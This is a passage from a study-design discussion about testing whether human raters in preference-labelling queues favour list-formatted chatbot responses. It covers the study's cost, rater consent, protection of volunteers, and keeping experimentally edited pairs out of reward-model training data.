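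The in-house audit helps explain why an experimental result fails to predict live labelling. Suppose the company's raters also choose the list version 80 percent of the time when comparing near-copies, but the live effect is only 3 points. The raters and guidelines are then unlikely to be responsible, and the more likely cause is that lists matter less when the responses also differ in substance. If the raters instead choose the list only 60 percent of the time, the difference is at least partly due to the people or their instructions. Forster and Neugebauer had no such intermediate step, which is one reason their result is so hard to interpret.

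### Cost, consent and contaminated training data

The three experiments and the repeated judgements require 7,400 labels, which would cost £2,220 at the 30 pence per pair that Hosking and colleagues paid for quality scores. The company wants labels for the 800 unedited pairs anyway. Specialist raters, or raters who write a justification for every choice, would cost far more, and having people read the edits adds to the cost. The price is still small compared with that of a large preference data set. Access to the queue is likely to be harder to obtain than the money.

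Raters in a live queue can't give fully informed consent to each edited pair without learning which pairs were edited. The company can tell them when they join that some items are experimental, explain the study afterwards, and let them withdraw their choices. It should pay for experimental items as usual and never use them to assess anyone's work. A general notice might make raters slightly more suspicious, but equally so for both versions.

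Volunteers on a public chatbot site need more protection because they may act on the answers they receive. Turning prose into a list does them little harm, but planting a factual error to test whether confident wording hides it could do real harm. That experiment should be run in a separate study, with paid participants who are told about the error at the end. Forster and Neugebauer faced a related problem because their study took up employers' time with applicants who didn't exist. They sent each company only one application, partly to limit that burden.

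Edited pairs can also enter the data that trains the reward model. Their labels are genuine choices, but half of the chosen responses have lists because of a coin toss, and all of them carry traces of the rewriting model's style. The simplest rule is to tag every edited pair at creation and keep it out of the training set and any public release. Because the researchers sampled the pairs at random from those that could take either format, removing them makes such pairs slightly rarer but doesn't otherwise distort the data.

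Some developers might prefer to keep the randomised pairs in the training data, because they would help a reward model separate the effect of lists from the effects of length and better content. A developer that does this needs other pairs to test whether the model's preference for lists has changed.

Even with tagging, a rater who has judged many rewritten responses may start to judge ordinary ones differently, and those labels do go into training. Keeping the edited pairs to a small share of the queue limits this effect. In a queue of 100,000 pairs, the live experiment would account for about 3 percent. The company can check for a lasting effect by leaving some raters out of the experiment and comparing their later labels with everyone else's.
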